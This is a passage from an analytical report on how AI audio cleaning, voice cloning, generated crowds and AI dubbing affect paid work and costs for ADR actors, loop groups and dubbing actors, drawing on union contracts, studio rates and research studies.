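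The table combines the main costs for one day performer paid the US minimum. It uses Respeecher's range for the room, on the assumption that this includes the engineer, and leaves out the supervisor, travel and later editing.

| | One hour | Four hours | Eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor, with 22% contributions | $783 | $783 | $1,565 |
| Room and engineer | $150–500 | $600–2,000 | $1,200–4,000 |
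| Total | $933–1,283 | $1,383–2,783 | $2,765–5,565 |

The actor's fee accounts for 61 to 84 per cent of the total cost of a one-hour session and 28 to 57 per cent of a four-hour one. For someone with two lines to fix, that fee is most of what a tool can save.

Respeecher estimates that a quick session on an independent film costs $500 to $1,500, which fits the one-hour column. It also warns that a few hours spread over several scenes and actors can cost $5,000 to $50,000 or more. Even in the most expensive room, it would take 100 hours to reach $50,000, so the upper figure must consist mostly of actors' fees, travel or delays.

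### The calendar

Respeecher argues that the hourly rate is rarely the biggest part of an ADR session's cost. Lead actors have usually moved on to other work by the time the film needs them, and a missed session can delay the final mix by a week. The contract requires weekly performers to return when asked, but those with other jobs only have to cooperate as far as they can.

Under Prospect's default terms for bookings without a contract, a crew member whose confirmed start moves by up to 15 working days gets 20 per cent of their normal rate for the length of the delay. A re-recording mixer on a film with a budget of £15 million to £30 million earns at least £79 an hour, or £3,160 for a 40-hour week. A week's delay therefore costs at least £632 for the mixer alone, more than the £480 that four hours in Bleach's studio cost. Respeecher is probably right on this point, even though it has an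 interest in saying so.

Productions can reduce the risk without AI by scheduling actors early and using remote sessions. BlockReel advises fixing the actors' dates four weeks before the picture edit is final. 80 Hertz's *ADR production work* describes two stages in Manchester with links that let the director and dialogue editor listen from anywhere. Remote recording saves fares and travelling time but costs more per hour under both Bleach's price list and Prospect's terms.

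The same default terms limit what a tool can save late in the process. A production that cancels a confirmed booking with three to ten working days' notice owes a week's pay, and with less notice it owes two weeks' pay. If cleaning removes the need for an ADR supervisor booked at £445 a day, but the production only finds this out a week beforehand, it still owes £2,225. The saving is largest if the dialogue editor tests the damaged lines before anyone books the session.

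### Why sessions fall more slowly than lines

Under the half-day rule, an actor earns the same for recording one line as for thirty, as long as the session stays under four hours. If a tool repairs half of an actor's lines, the producer saves some studio time but still pays the actor's full fee. The producer avoids the fee only if the tool repairs every line.

Suppose an actor has n lines on the ADR list, all because of noise, and a cleaning tool rescues each line with probability 0.8. If each line succeeds or fails independently of the others, the actor avoids the session with probability

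0.8ⁿ

An actor avoids an ADR session only if the tool repairs all of their lines. If it repairs each line with probability 0.8, independently of the others, an actor with two lines avoids the session with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For an actor with twelve lines, the probability is about 0.07.

Lines in a real film are not independent. If one microphone recorded a whole part beside the same road, the tool may well rescue every line or none. At that extreme, each actor avoids the session with probability 0.8. Most parts fall between that extreme and independence. Suppose four in five actors worked in fairly easy conditions, where the tool rescues each line with probability 0.95, and the rest worked in bad conditions, where the probability is only 0.2. The average is still 0.8, and the middle row shows the results.

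| How the lines succeed or fail | Lines rescued on average | Two-line actor avoids session | Twelve-line actor avoids session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 80% | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Partly together | 80% | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| All together | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The 0.8 and the conditions behind the middle row are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figure. Whenever an actor's lines don't all succeed or fail together, having more lines makes the session harder to avoid. If lines are independent, the tool would have to rescue 94 per cent of them for the twelve-line actor to have an even chance of avoiding the session.

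The calculation also assumes that every line is on the list because of noise, but cleaning can't fix a rewritten line. If a quarter of the lines were there for other reasons, the chance of fixing any one line would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. The two-line actor would then have a 0.36 chance of avoiding the session, and the twelve-line actor's chance would be close to zero.

If a film has ten actors with two noisy lines each and five with twelve, the tool repairs an average of 64 of the 80 lines. If the result for each line is independent, the tool removes only about 7 of the 15 sessions, or 45 per cent, and saves about $5,280 in pay and contributions at the minimum rate. If it repairs either all or none of each actor's lines, it removes 12 sessions and saves about $9,390.

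Producers also have a reason to fit more work into the sessions that remain. Once an actor has to come in for one line, recording ten more costs almost nothing until the four hours run out. The editor may as well re-record borderline lines that cleaning has only just saved, and the director can try new readings. Respeecher estimates that each finished minute of dialogue takes about an hour in the studio, so four hours cover about four minutes, or many short lines. If a tool removes some of an actor's lines from the list but not all of them, the actor loses pay only if the original list ran to more than about four minutes.

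### What this means for small parts

In the example, the actors who stop getting calls are mostly those with one or two lines. A lead with many lines still comes in, perhaps for a shorter session. Actors in small parts are also more likely to be paid the minimum and less likely to have a looping day built into their contracts, so the $642 they lose is often extra pay, while the leads who still come in often find the session an inconvenience.

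Actors on the minimum rate also have less protection against having their voices replaced. The 2014 agreement bars producers from dubbing a performer's voice with someone else's except in certain cases, such as when the performer isn't available or a foreign release requires it. This covers day performers only above a certain daily rate. According to GreenSlate, that rate rose from $1,300 to $1,600 in 2026, so a day performer on $1,283 is not covered.

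So far there has been little money in exploiting this gap. A performer hired to speak one character's lines earns at least a full day's pay, twice what the original actor gets for a short recall. The same minimum probably applies when a union performer supplies the new reading for voice conversion. At the minimum rate, then, converting a stand-in's voice costs more in wages than recalling the original actor. Conversion makes more sense when the actor is expensive or unavailable, or when someone already on the payroll can supply the reading, as the editor did on *The Brutalist*. Text-to-speech needs no stand-in, so it is the bigger threat to small parts if it becomes good enough for short, plain lines.

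### What could bring sessions back

Cheaper repairs may lead productions to record more lines that need repair. A director who expects software to remove traffic noise can agree to a location that the sound mixer would once have opposed. Gregg Araki's scene beside the busy road worked out, but some of these scenes won't, and the actors will have to re-record their lines.

Computer voices also make rewriting easier. An editor can use one to try a new line in the rough cut in a few minutes, so more new lines are likely to reach the director and end up in the final film. Each of those lines needs either a session or a clone, and under the 2026 contract a clone speaking a new plot line will often need the actor's consent. A producer who has to contact the actor anyway may find it simpler to book a session.

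Versions of a title for airlines or stricter ratings also need new dialogue, but this more often lengthens an existing session than adds another.

In the example, if a tool rescues 80 per cent of noisy lines, films would need five times as many noisy lines to keep the number of re-recorded lines unchanged. But with independent lines, the tool removes only 45 per cent of sessions, so an increase of about 82 per cent in the number of actors with damaged lines would restore the number of sessions, assuming the same mix of parts. Sessions could therefore stay level while the number of re-recorded lines fell sharply.

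There is some reason to doubt that demand will grow that much. By Jeff Gomillion's account, ADR had already shrunk sharply by about 2006, as wireless microphones and digital editing spread. Filmmakers may have responded to those tools by choosing noisier locations, but not enough to offset the decline. This is one mixer's recollection, though, and it concerns the number of lines, not sessions.

### Who keeps the saving

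When noise reduction makes a session unnecessary, the producer saves the actor's fee. Under the contract, actors are paid for looping only when they come in. Noise reduction doesn't require their consent, so they have nothing to bargain with and may never learn that there might have been a session.

Part of the saving from avoiding an ADR session pays for cleaning the audio. Bleach charges £100 an hour for cleaning audio in stereo and £140 in surround sound, compared with £120 for recording a voice to picture. Because these rates are similar, most of the gain comes from avoiding the actor's fee and saving time in the schedule. A sound company working for a fixed price keeps the benefit of any hours it saves until producers start to expect a lower quote.

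When a generated line needs the actor's consent, the actor can ask for a fee. An actor on the minimum who comes in for an hour earns $642 and gives up some time, while the session costs the producer between $933 and $1,283, plus the risk to the schedule. If the producer instead offers $700 for the right to generate the line, the actor earns more without coming in. With contributions, the fee costs the producer about $854, which leaves between $79 and $429, plus the value of a simpler schedule, to pay for making the voice.

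This result would change if the producer had to pay a full day's minimum for the replica, as the 2026 contract requires for a performer the producer hasn't hired. That fee is $1,283 before contributions, the same as the total cost of a one-hour session in the most expensive room. At that price, a producer would clone the voice of an actor paid the minimum only to avoid a scheduling problem. A producer working with an expensive actor could still save a great deal, unless the actor also asked for a fee in line with their normal rate.

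The cost of the software matters too, but Respeecher's comparison gives an hourly price for the ADR room and none for its own service. Building a voice model costs roughly the same for two lines as for two hundred, which favours cloning the leads, who have many lines and appear in every episode or sequel. Cleaning, by contrast, mostly removes sessions for small parts.

Changes that need no consent, such as swapping one word, usually carry no fee. Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026) quotes the union as saying that the new agreement strengthens "consent and compensation", but these protections don't help an actor when a change is exempt from both.

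### Claims about how much ADR has changed

In an article advertising its service, Respeecher says that its voice cloning covers "a large share" of traditional ADR sessions. It doesn't give the number of sessions before and after. The article assigns pickups, word swaps and translation to AI, and leaves new readings, late story changes and airline versions to the studio. But it defines pickups as lines that fix wording or add missing information, and many late story changes do the same, so Respeecher's clients will have to decide which of those lines to record in the studio.

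BlockReel's estimate of the share of dialogue that sound teams mark for re-recording counts only lines that editors couldn't clean. If the estimate were accurate, ADR would still be a large job after cleaning. But BlockReel's guide gives no earlier figure, so it doesn't show whether the share has fallen.

SAG-AFTRA may have better evidence in its own files. The 2014 agreement requires performers hired for dialogue replacement to complete a report for each session, with a copy for the union. The form records the date, the production, the hours worked and the number of characters voiced. Comparing reports from before and after AI cleaning became common would show whether that work has shrunk, though probably not how many original actors came back to redo their own lines.

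## Loop groups and AI crowd voices

Better cleaning tools take little work away from loop groups, because extras in a restaurant scene only mouth their conversations, which leaves little recorded chatter to clean. If forty people really talked, their voices would spill into the stars' microphones, and the chatter would change abruptly whenever the picture editor cut to another take. Jessica Gee George and Grant George, who run the company Looping Atlanta, say in Backstage's *What Voice Actors Should Know About Looping, ADR + Walla* that if the microphones do pick up an extra who is prominent on screen, the loop group replaces those words too.

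### Building the crowd

The production tells the loop group's leader how many actors it will pay for and sends the scenes with the cues marked. Looping Atlanta's groups usually have between six and 25 actors, though it has used as many as 50 for a stadium or a battlefield. A television show may have 35 cues and a film more than 300. The leader casts for the setting, hiring Italian speakers for scenes in Italy, and tells the actors what to research.

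Loop group actors need research because they improvise nearly everything. Jason Harris, who founded the loop group company the Looping Division, says in Northeastern University's *Loop groups, Hollywood’s under the radar heroes, could be under threat* that an actor playing a police dispatcher has to know the codes for the specific city. For a Victorian pub, the supervising sound editor Nina Hartstone looks up the price of a pint and the names that drinkers might have called each other. She says in Tonebenders' *Loop Group Roundtable Talk* that she has to be careful with the names because once she suggests one, every actor uses it.

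If two extras are visibly talking behind the star, the loop group actors watch their lips and make up words that fit. This is harder than ordinary ADR, where actors can listen to what they said on set. For a radio call, the New York recording engineer Bobby Johanson gives the actor a real walkie-talkie. He records the clean voice on one track and the sound from a second handset on another, so the mixer can use either.

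Fight scenes need "efforts", which are grunts, gasps and heavy breathing. Looping Atlanta spends much of its day recording these with loopers who sound like the principal actors, many of whom dislike doing their own or do them badly. The company is also often asked to find sound-alikes for stars in television and airline versions, which suggests that the practice is more common than Hinton thought. Voice cloning directly threatens this sound-alike work, because a copy of the star's own voice can now speak the milder lines used in those versions.

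Much of the skill is in moving around the room. For an indoor scene, Johanson has actors walk from one corner to the other while they talk, so that their voices grow and fade as they pass the microphone. An outdoor scene would have no room echo, so they walk past the microphone, then turn and continue backwards, still facing it. Ann Hadsell, a sound editor and mixer, describes a version called the donut, in which actors walk in a circle and each says something as they pass the microphone. For one session, a dozen people waltzed around Johanson's studio while holding conversations.

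Loop group lines have to go unnoticed. On his first loop group job, for *The Town*, Dennis Staroselsky gave a policeman in the background a remark about a French cruller, and the session stopped because the line would have drawn attention. Ryan Bartley, a voice actress who does a lot of loop group work, calls it "unfunny improv" in Pro Audio Suite's *The Hidden World of Loopers* (2025). Some directors prefer the actors to mumble as if they had marbles in their mouths, so that the crowd doesn't compete with the dialogue.

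The dialogue supervisor Brian Bowles finds that actors never fill a two-second gap well at first, so he lets them carry on for 40 or 50 seconds, until they use up their prepared lines and begin talking like ordinary people. Four or five such conversations, recorded around a table with cutlery and glasses, can supply every restaurant scene in a film.

### What the work is worth

Loop group actors earn the same $1,283 minimum as day performers, plus residuals when the film or programme is shown again, streamed or sold on disc. According to Staroselsky, who teaches theatre at Northeastern, looping is some actors' main source of income.

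An actor who works 40 days a year therefore earns

40 × $1,283 = $51,320

before residuals, tax and any agent's commission. Forty days is less than one a week, but few actors can count on that many. Only a handful of companies in Los Angeles and New York specialise in the work, and they compete hard for it. Harris says that a company bidding for a series may be bidding for five years of employment. If a series has ten episodes a year and each needs one day of looping, a regular member of the group earns $12,830 a year from it, or $64,150 over five years at the current rate.

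The group's leader decides who gets those days, and actors who bypass the leader can suffer for it. The Georges watched a talented actor lose years of work after he handed his résumé to a sound supervisor. Leaders also have to make room for "political hires", the loopers' term for cousins and girlfriends of people on the production.

With pension and health contributions, eight actors cost a producer about $12,500 a day and twenty cost about $31,300. Producers were already hiring smaller groups before AI crowds were a practical alternative. A looper who works with Bartley remembers groups of 18 or 22 on films, and says the television shows he typically works on now use four, six or perhaps eight. Films and television shows have different budgets, so his comparison may exaggerate the decline. But Hartstone also says she never seems to have the budget for the crowd she wants. Some AI voices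 would therefore add to crowds that would otherwise have been too small, without taking a day's work from anyone.

### Recorded libraries and generated crowds

The oldest alternative to a loop group is a library of recorded crowds. Actors often perform these too. TravSonic, for example, made a set of crowd recordings sold through the stock-media company Artlist. It directed voice actors in a studio and added recordings of real events. Any number of productions can use the same performance.

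A crowd recording from a sound library may be the wrong size or have the wrong mood, and if the scene is longer than the recording, the audience may hear it repeat. Krotos, a sound software company, added a Crowd Generator to its main product to address these problems. According to Sound On Sound's *Krotos Studio gains Crowd Generator tool*, an editor can set the number of voices, their intensity and the balance of men and women, starting from presets such as a murmuring crowd or a wedding celebration.

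The wedding preset would have been somewhat useful for *Caught Stealing*, in which two gunmen open fire at a wedding. Staroselsky's group had to perform the guests enjoying the party and then reacting to the shots. An editor could join a happy crowd to a frightened one, but would still need voices for the moment when individual guests realise what is happening.

Other products generate a crowd from a written description. A user of Morphic's *Crowd sound effects* describes the number of people and what they are doing, and the company says its software builds a group for the location. A ProVideo Coalition writer used sound effects generated by ElevenLabs in an edited conference talk, in which a clone of him addressed an AI-generated audience. He found the tool very fast for basic sounds, though it didn't always produce exactly what he wanted.

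An audience's general hum is easy for such software to produce, but film scenes often need the sound of a particular place. For *An investigation of AI integration in sound designer workflows and experiences*, Garcia and Reiss (2026) surveyed 76 people who work with sound and interviewed 20 of them. Interviewees said general-purpose models couldn't properly reproduce settings such as a Ugandan market or 1920s Mexico. Survey respondents preferred tools with detailed controls to those that work only from a written prompt. The study covers sound design in general, and its participants had a stake in the results, but a loop group's research into beer prices and police codes supplies the kind of detail they found missing.

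### Many voices from text

Text-to-speech gives an editor more control, because each person in the crowd can have a separate voice and script. *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* (2026) describes how to assemble a conversation this way. The software generates each speaking turn separately in a cloned voice, then adds pauses of random length, slight overlaps, small changes in loudness, the sound of a room and occasional noises of agreement from the listener.

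The researchers wanted conversations for training speech software, for which random overlaps are good enough. In a real argument, though, people interrupt because of what they have just heard. Some newer systems generate both sides of a conversation together. *Multi-Speaker Conversational Audio Deepfake* (2026) used one of Google's systems to make part of a research collection of fake conversations, because the system produces laughter and a more natural back-and-forth. That part had only two different voices. The rest came from separately generated lines joined with pauses of about half a second, which would sound too orderly for a scene such as a bar fight.

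Sound crews have already tried something similar with human voices. During the pandemic, loop group actors recorded at home, each on a separate microphone, while watching one another on Zoom. Johanson and Bowles told Tonebenders in early 2022 that they could now remove the one voice that spoils an otherwise perfect take. But every voice was close to the microphone, nobody could walk past it, and the actors had trouble playing off each other. Some mixers used sound from the set or from effects libraries instead. Hartstone says that adding artificial space to recordings like these makes them less believable.

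A text-to-speech crowd is also built from separate, close-sounding voices that someone has to place in a room. The pandemic recordings had the advantage of being performed by actors. But Johanson got "really decent" home recordings for an HBO period drama, so a crowd built from separate voices can be good enough for expensive television.

### Many voices from a few people

Voice conversion still needs someone to perform the crowd. In 2022, Abigail Savage, a sound editor and actor at Red Hook Post in Brooklyn, was using Respeecher to create background voices for film projects. When a scene needed people chatting in the background, she would normally hire a loop group or, on a smaller budget, record whoever was in the studio. With the software, she performed both sides of a conversation herself and chose AI voices to fit, which she described to CineMontage as "creating my own loop group."

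Savage found that some converted voices sounded flat or didn't match her performance, although updates had improved this. The conversions were also slow. Newer versions may have fixed both problems, but they can't remove a limit of the method itself. If one person performs twelve diners, all twelve are likely to share her rhythm and her way of trailing off. She also can't interrupt herself without recording the two parts separately.

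Loop groups have a milder version of this problem, because they often build a large crowd by recording the same people three or four times. Four actors recorded four times give 16 speakers but only four voices. Converting each pass into different voices would hide the repetition while keeping the actors' reactions to one another, at least within each pass. Conversion could therefore plausibly shrink a group of twelve to four, but it seems less likely to replace the last four.

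A crowd also needs far less from any one actor than a starring role does. Staroselsky worries more about working actors selling their voices than about studios copying his without permission. Audiences don't know the people in a crowd, so a few dozen willing sellers could supply any number of films, and other loopers would gain nothing by refusing to sell.

### Patel and Harris

Rupal Patel, a Northeastern professor of communication sciences who co-founded the synthetic voice company VocaliD, puts loop groups among the "low hanging fruit" for AI. Much about the work supports her view, since the audience has no earlier performance to compare the voices with and mixers keep them quiet. SonicScoop's *Audio Post Artistry*, an account of a session for *Boardwalk Empire*, describes actors speaking crisp lines that almost no viewer could make out.

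Harris thinks the quietness of the work makes it harder to imitate, at least for now. He says a half-mumbled line can bring a scene to life, and that with a group of eight street kids or policemen in a station, "AI turns it into kind of a mess". Neither he nor Patel is neutral, since Harris sells human performances and Patel helped to found a company that sells synthetic voices.

Patel and Harris are probably thinking of different cues. Patel's argument is strongest for a distant murmur, and Harris's for the people Bowles places four to 15 feet behind the leads, close enough for the audience to catch a word or notice a mouth. A typical session includes both. Because producers pay loopers by the day, using software only for the murmurs wouldn't eliminate the session, but it would remove the main reason to hire so many people. If four actors instead of eight could cover the remaining cues,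 the producer would save about $6,260 and four people would each lose $1,283. Harris expects loop groups to exist in five years but says looping might no longer provide a living. An actor whose work fell from 40 days to 20 would earn $25,660.

A listening test could show how well the software now performs. A sound team would make the crowd for one scene four ways: with a full loop group, library recordings, text-to-speech, and a few actors whose voices are converted. It would mix each version at its normal level under the same dialogue, then ask viewers who didn't know the methods whether anything distracted them. The team would have to score murmurs, visible mouths, radio calls and efforts separately, since an average could look acceptable even if a method failed completely at efforts. Mixers should take the test too, because they decide what goes into the film and may reject crowds that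 most viewers would accept.

Even a clear result wouldn't show what producers do with the tools. To find that out, researchers would have to count the performers hired for each episode and the characters each one voiced, and compare productions that use AI crowds with similar ones that don't. In a before-and-after count alone, a decline that had already begun would look like an effect of AI.

Temporary tracks could also distort such a count. Walden reports in *Noises Off* that the Editors Guild's technology committee told members in December 2024 that an actor must replace any AI voice used as a placeholder, and that someone on the dialogue team would have to keep track of every such voice. An AI murmur from the rough cut is much easier to overlook than a line of dialogue, and the studio contract may not treat it as a Synthetic. If the murmur stays in the finished film, the production may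 never record that it hired a smaller group because of it.

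## AI dubbing and the work of dubbing actors

ADR replaces some of an actor's lines, whereas dubbing a film into another language replaces all the dialogue. *Dubbing in Practice* (Brannon, Virkar and Thompson, 2022) describes the usual process. A translator writes a fairly literal version of the script, and a dialogue adaptor rewrites it to fit the timing and the actors' lip movements. Voice actors then record it under a dubbing director, often changing words as they go. Software can now do all of these jobs, so a switch to AI dubbing can remove far more paid work than a tool that repairs a few noisy lines.

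### How software dubs a scene

Hong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PS-TTS*, built a fairly typical system for dubbing between Korean and English. It works through a scene like this:

1. One program separates the speech from the music and background sound. A studio can skip this step if it already has the soundtrack without dialogue that sound departments make for foreign versions.
2. A speech recogniser writes down the words, and another program marks when each one starts and ends.
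3. The software groups the lines by speaker, so that each character keeps one voice.
4. A translation program translates each line.
5. A language model rewords the translation until it takes about as long to say as the original.
6. Text-to-speech speaks the new line in a copy of the original actor's voice.
7. The software mixes the new speech with the music and background sound.

Early mistakes in AI dubbing carry through to the finished dub. If the speech recogniser misses a "not", the foreign audience hears a fluent line with the opposite meaning. A human adaptor watching the scene would probably notice the mistake. A studio can avoid this mistake by giving the software the script.

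### A line that is too long for the mouth

Suppose an actor says "I told you not to open that door" in 1.8 seconds. A faithful German translation is "Ich habe dir doch gesagt, dass du diese Tür nicht öffnen sollst", which has 16 syllables, compared with nine in the English line.

Hong and colleagues first estimate how fast the actor speaks. Their text-to-speech program predicts how long it would take to say the original line, and they compare this with the time the actor took, leaving out any pauses. If the program predicts 2.0 seconds for the English, the actor took 1.8 / 2.0, or 0.9, of the predicted time. They then apply the same ratio to the translation. If the program predicts 3.0 seconds for the German, the line should last

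0.9 × 3.0 = 2.7 seconds

The dubbed line is 0.9 seconds too long. It would have to run at almost nine syllables a second to fit, compared with five in the English. At its natural speed, it would continue after the actor's mouth had closed.

The system rewords the line instead. It accepts a version whose length is within about 0.3 seconds of the original's and that scores at least 0.75 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. If a version fails, ChatGPT-4o writes another, up to 60 times. For example, "Ich sagte doch, die Tür bleibt zu" ("I did say the door stays shut") has eight syllables. If the program predicts 1.9 seconds for it, the line lasts 1.71 seconds and fits. But this version drops the words for "you" and "open", which matters if the scene is about who opened the door.

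The system then tries to match the lips. The language model writes 60 more versions, and the software compares the vowels in each with the vowels in the original, because vowels largely determine the visible shape of the mouth. It lines them up with dynamic time warping, the same method that fits a re-recorded line to the picture. The German "zu" would probably do well here, since it rounds the lips much as "door" does. The best version of the system chooses the line with the highest total of

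1.6 × L + 0.4 × M

L measures how well the vowels match and M measures how good the translation is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A line with an L of 0.9 and an M of 0.6 scores 1.68. A better translation with an L of 0.7 and an M of 0.9 scores only 1.48, so the system rejects it.

Matching the lips therefore counts four times as much as preserving the meaning, and the translations lose some of the original meaning. For film dialogue translated from Korean to English, average similarity of meaning fell from 76.5 out of 100 in the first translation to 68.2 in the final version. From English to Korean, it fell from 80.0 to 76.7.

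### How closely professional dubs follow the lips

Professional dubbers make a different trade-off. Brannon and colleagues, two of whom worked at Amazon, collected about 320 hours of Amazon's own television shows and based their comparisons on the 36 hours that had both German and Spanish dubs of an English original.

The timing score is the time when both the original and dubbing actors are speaking divided by the time when either is, so a perfect match scores 1. The professional dubs averaged 0.66, with a median of 0.73. The long German line in the example would score 1.8 / 2.7, or 0.67, if it started on time. The software would therefore reject a line timed about as well as the average line in a professional dub.

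Dubbers took only slightly more care with timing when the speaker's mouth was visible. The timing score was 0.684 for lines marked as on-screen and 0.662 for lines marked as off-screen. Fewer than one line in ten had either mark, and the marks may appear only in scenes that mixed on-screen and off-screen lines, so the real difference could be larger.

The lips matched even less often. Brannon and colleagues grouped speech sounds that look alike on the mouth, such as "p" and "b". In on-screen speech, the dub and the original had the same mouth shape only about 12.4 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because small timing errors would turn matches into misses. But matches were also more common than chance in off-screen speech, where viewers can't see the speaker's mouth, and the researchers attributed this to names and similar words in the two languages.

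The dubbing actors' speaking speed varied less from line to line than the original actors' did, which suggests that they seldom rushed or dragged a line to make it fit. Translations of on-screen lines scored as well as those of off-screen lines on two automatic measures, so the adaptors don't seem to have sacrificed meaning to match lip movements.

The dubs also followed the original performance in ways that a script doesn't record. When the original actor's pitch was high in a line, the dubbing actor's usually was too (a correlation of 0.79, partly because high-voiced characters get high-voiced actors). The link was weaker for individual words, but a dubbing actor who heard stress on "told" still tended to stress the German word for it. An AI dub made from a transcript loses most of this information unless the developers add a way to carry it over.

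Exact lip sync may matter less to audiences than engineers assume. Di Giovanni and Romero-Fresco found in eye-tracking research that viewers unconsciously avoid looking at mouths when a dub doesn't match them. Brannon and colleagues cite this research and conclude that developers should pay more attention to natural voices and good translation. Their conclusion fits viewers' main complaint about Amazon's later AI dubs, which was the acting.

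### Outscoring the actors on lip sync

Hong and colleagues compared their system with professional dubs on 15 film clips of 10 to 15 seconds, each with a clearly visible speaking face. They used SyncNet, the network that compares sound with lip movements, to calculate the distance between the two. A lower distance means a closer match.

| | Korean film dubbed into English | English film dubbed into Korean |
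|---|---|---|
| Original dialogue | 8.28 | 9.90 |
| Professional dub | 11.12 | 10.85 |
| Text-to-speech without rewording | 10.90 | 10.91 |
| Text-to-speech with rewording | 10.56 | 10.18 |

The system beat the professional actors in both directions, but the figures don't measure acting, and the actors set a low bar because professional dubs match the lips only loosely. Text-to-speech without any rewording also beat the actors in one direction, which suggests that the measure is noisy on so few clips. When the researchers changed how they detected pauses, the distance for dubs into English rose to 11.06, although they thought the pauses looked more natural.

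On a second set of 40 short recordings, the reworded lines cut the average distance from 12.67 to 12.18. Hong and colleagues report a 7.3 per cent improvement, but their figures work out to 3.9 per cent. The speech scored 2.61 on UTMOS, the automatic rating of sound quality, compared with 2.75 for the real recordings.

### Changing the mouth to fit the words

Visual dubbing alters the actor's mouth in the picture to match the dubbed speech. A translator can then keep the better sentence instead of rewording it to fit the original lip movements, as long as it isn't much too long for the shot.

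Hong and colleagues ran their dubbed clips through a commercial program of this kind. The average distance between sound and lips fell from 10.37 to 8.97, slightly lower than for the original films. Video quality also fell, from 98 to 86 out of 100 on an automatic scale. A ten-second clip took 19 and a half minutes to process. At that speed, a 45-minute episode would take about 88 hours if every shot needed processing, though a studio could shorten this by using more computers and skipping shots where nobody's mouth is visible.

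How visual dubbing affects jobs depends on who speaks the translated lines. In the Swedish film *Watch the Skies*, the actors performed their own lines in English, and software altered their mouths to match. The American Translators Association's *When AI Doesn't Replace Jobs* (2025) uses the film as its example. The title fits the Swedish cast, who got extra work, but the production didn't need the English dubbing actors who would have voiced an ordinary dub.

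In September 2026 Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, released versions of the first two seasons of *Maxton Hall*, a German romance, in which software has altered the on-screen actors' mouths to match the English dub. The service kept the dubbing actors, and Amazon describes the audio as "human-dubbed". It plans to release the third season with the same feature on 9 December and to extend the feature to other titles. TechSpot's *Amazon's Prime Video is using AI to make dubbed actors' mouths match* (2026) notes that the company hasn't explained how much of the process is automatic. A Stuff journalist who tried the feature found it "surprisingly accurate".

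The table compares these approaches with dubs that use AI voices.

| Method | Who performs the translated lines | Likely effect on dubbing actors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dub | Dubbing actors | They keep the work |
| Altered mouths, as in *Maxton Hall* | Dubbing actors | They keep the work, and may get more if viewers watch more dubs |
| Altered mouths, as in *Watch the Skies* | The original cast | They lose the work to the original cast |
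| Voice conversion into the original actor's voice | A performer whose own voice the audience doesn't hear | Some keep work, but one person can play several parts |
| Text-to-speech, in a cloned or generic voice | Nobody | They lose the work |

A producer can also combine the two kinds of AI, using software to alter the mouths and a clone of the star's voice to speak the lines. The producer would then need neither the dubbing actors nor the star's time, and viewers would lose one of the few visible signs that they were watching a dub. The US studio contract's new rule on cloned dubs gives only the star a say.

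### Would anyone have dubbed these titles?

Amazon began offering AI dubs on Prime Video in March 2025. Its staff worked with the software to check the quality. According to Amazon, the first 12 licensed films and series, which included *El Cid: La Leyenda* and *Long Lost*, "would not have been dubbed otherwise". If that is true, the dubs took no work from dubbing actors and gave viewers versions they would not have had.

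The claim is most plausible for videos that almost nobody would pay to dub, such as those of a cooking channel with 2,000 subscribers. YouTube and Meta dub videos that users upload, and *Explaining auto dubbing* (Rijo, 2026) puts the audience for AI dubbing at 6 million viewers a day. The claim is less plausible for popular fiction, which somebody may already have dubbed or may want to dub.

In late November 2025, viewers noticed English and Latin American Spanish dubs labelled "AI beta" on several Japanese animated titles on Prime Video. *Amazon Streamed AI English Dubs on Banana Fish* (Hodgkins, 2025) reports that one of these titles, the film *No Game, No Life Zero*, already had an English dub with human actors. The distributor Sentai Filmworks had shown it in American cinemas in 2017 and released it on disc in 2018, and another streaming service was offering it at the time. Prime Video's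 end credits listed the human cast, although the AI dub was completely different from theirs.

Amazon had said that it would use AI only on titles without "dubbing support". This title already had a dub, so that could be true only in the sense that Prime Video didn't have it. The company could have tried to license the dub, which might have brought further payments to the people who made it, depending on their contracts.

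*Banana Fish* fits Amazon's argument better. The series came out in 2018, and Prime Video had offered it to English speakers only with subtitles. Seven years without an English dub is fairly good evidence that nobody was about to make one. But an AI dub that stays on the service gives a distributor less reason to pay for a human dub later.

The dubs drew ridicule and anger. Engadget's *Amazon halts AI anime dub 'beta' after widespread ridicule* describes them as "completely devoid of any emotion" in dramatic moments, and many voice actors criticised them online. Kadokawa, the Japanese company behind *No Game, No Life Zero*, told Hodgkins that it hadn't approved an AI dub "in any form". A Kadokawa subsidiary owns most of Hodgkins's employer, Anime News Network. Sources at HIDIVE, which has the human dub, said the service hadn't known about the AI dub in advance.

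By 3 December, the protests had led Amazon to remove the English and Spanish AI dubs of both *Banana Fish* and *No Game, No Life Zero*, the two titles that got the most attention. It still offered the English AI dubs of *Pet* and *Journal of the Mysterious Creatures* and the Spanish AI dub of *Vinland Saga*. Amazon used human actors for *Maxton Hall*, its most-watched international original series, which suggests that for now it saves AI voices for titles that matter less to it.

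To test the platforms' argument properly, researchers would have to check whether each title already had a dub anywhere in the same language as the AI dub, and compare how many human dubs the platforms ordered before and after they started using AI. The comparison is needed because an AI dub can reach a new audience for one title and still lead a platform to order fewer human dubs overall.

### Germany's dispute with Netflix

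Netflix already pays German studios and actors to dub its own productions, so the argument about undubbed titles doesn't apply to those productions in Germany. The dispute there is about whether Netflix can use the actors' recordings to develop AI.

BFFS, the German actors' union, agreed terms with Netflix in December 2023 for further payments to dubbing actors when a title does well. BFFS's *Netflix-KI-Regelung Synchron-Schauspiel* (2025), an addition dated 30 April 2025, covers AI. Its main terms are:

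- Netflix may edit a recording digitally without asking, as long as the dialogue stays essentially as scripted or recorded. Noise reduction and changes to timing or pitch never need separate consent.
- Netflix needs an actor's separate and explicit consent to use a digital replica, meaning a recognisable copy of the actor's voice in a role the actor wasn't hired to play.
- It also needs separate consent for a synthetic voice made from the actor's recordings, even if nobody would recognise the actor in it.
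- The actor consents, where consent is necessary, to the use of the recordings so that Netflix can run, optimise and improve its AI systems.

The third term goes further than the US studio contract, which seems to give actors no individual right to refuse the use of their recordings to train a generic AI voice.

The fourth term caused the trouble because, although it doesn't contain the word "training", optimising and improving an AI system with recordings is hard to distinguish from training it. Netflix puts the terms in the standard contract that actors sign through the dubbing studios, so an actor who wants the job has to accept them.

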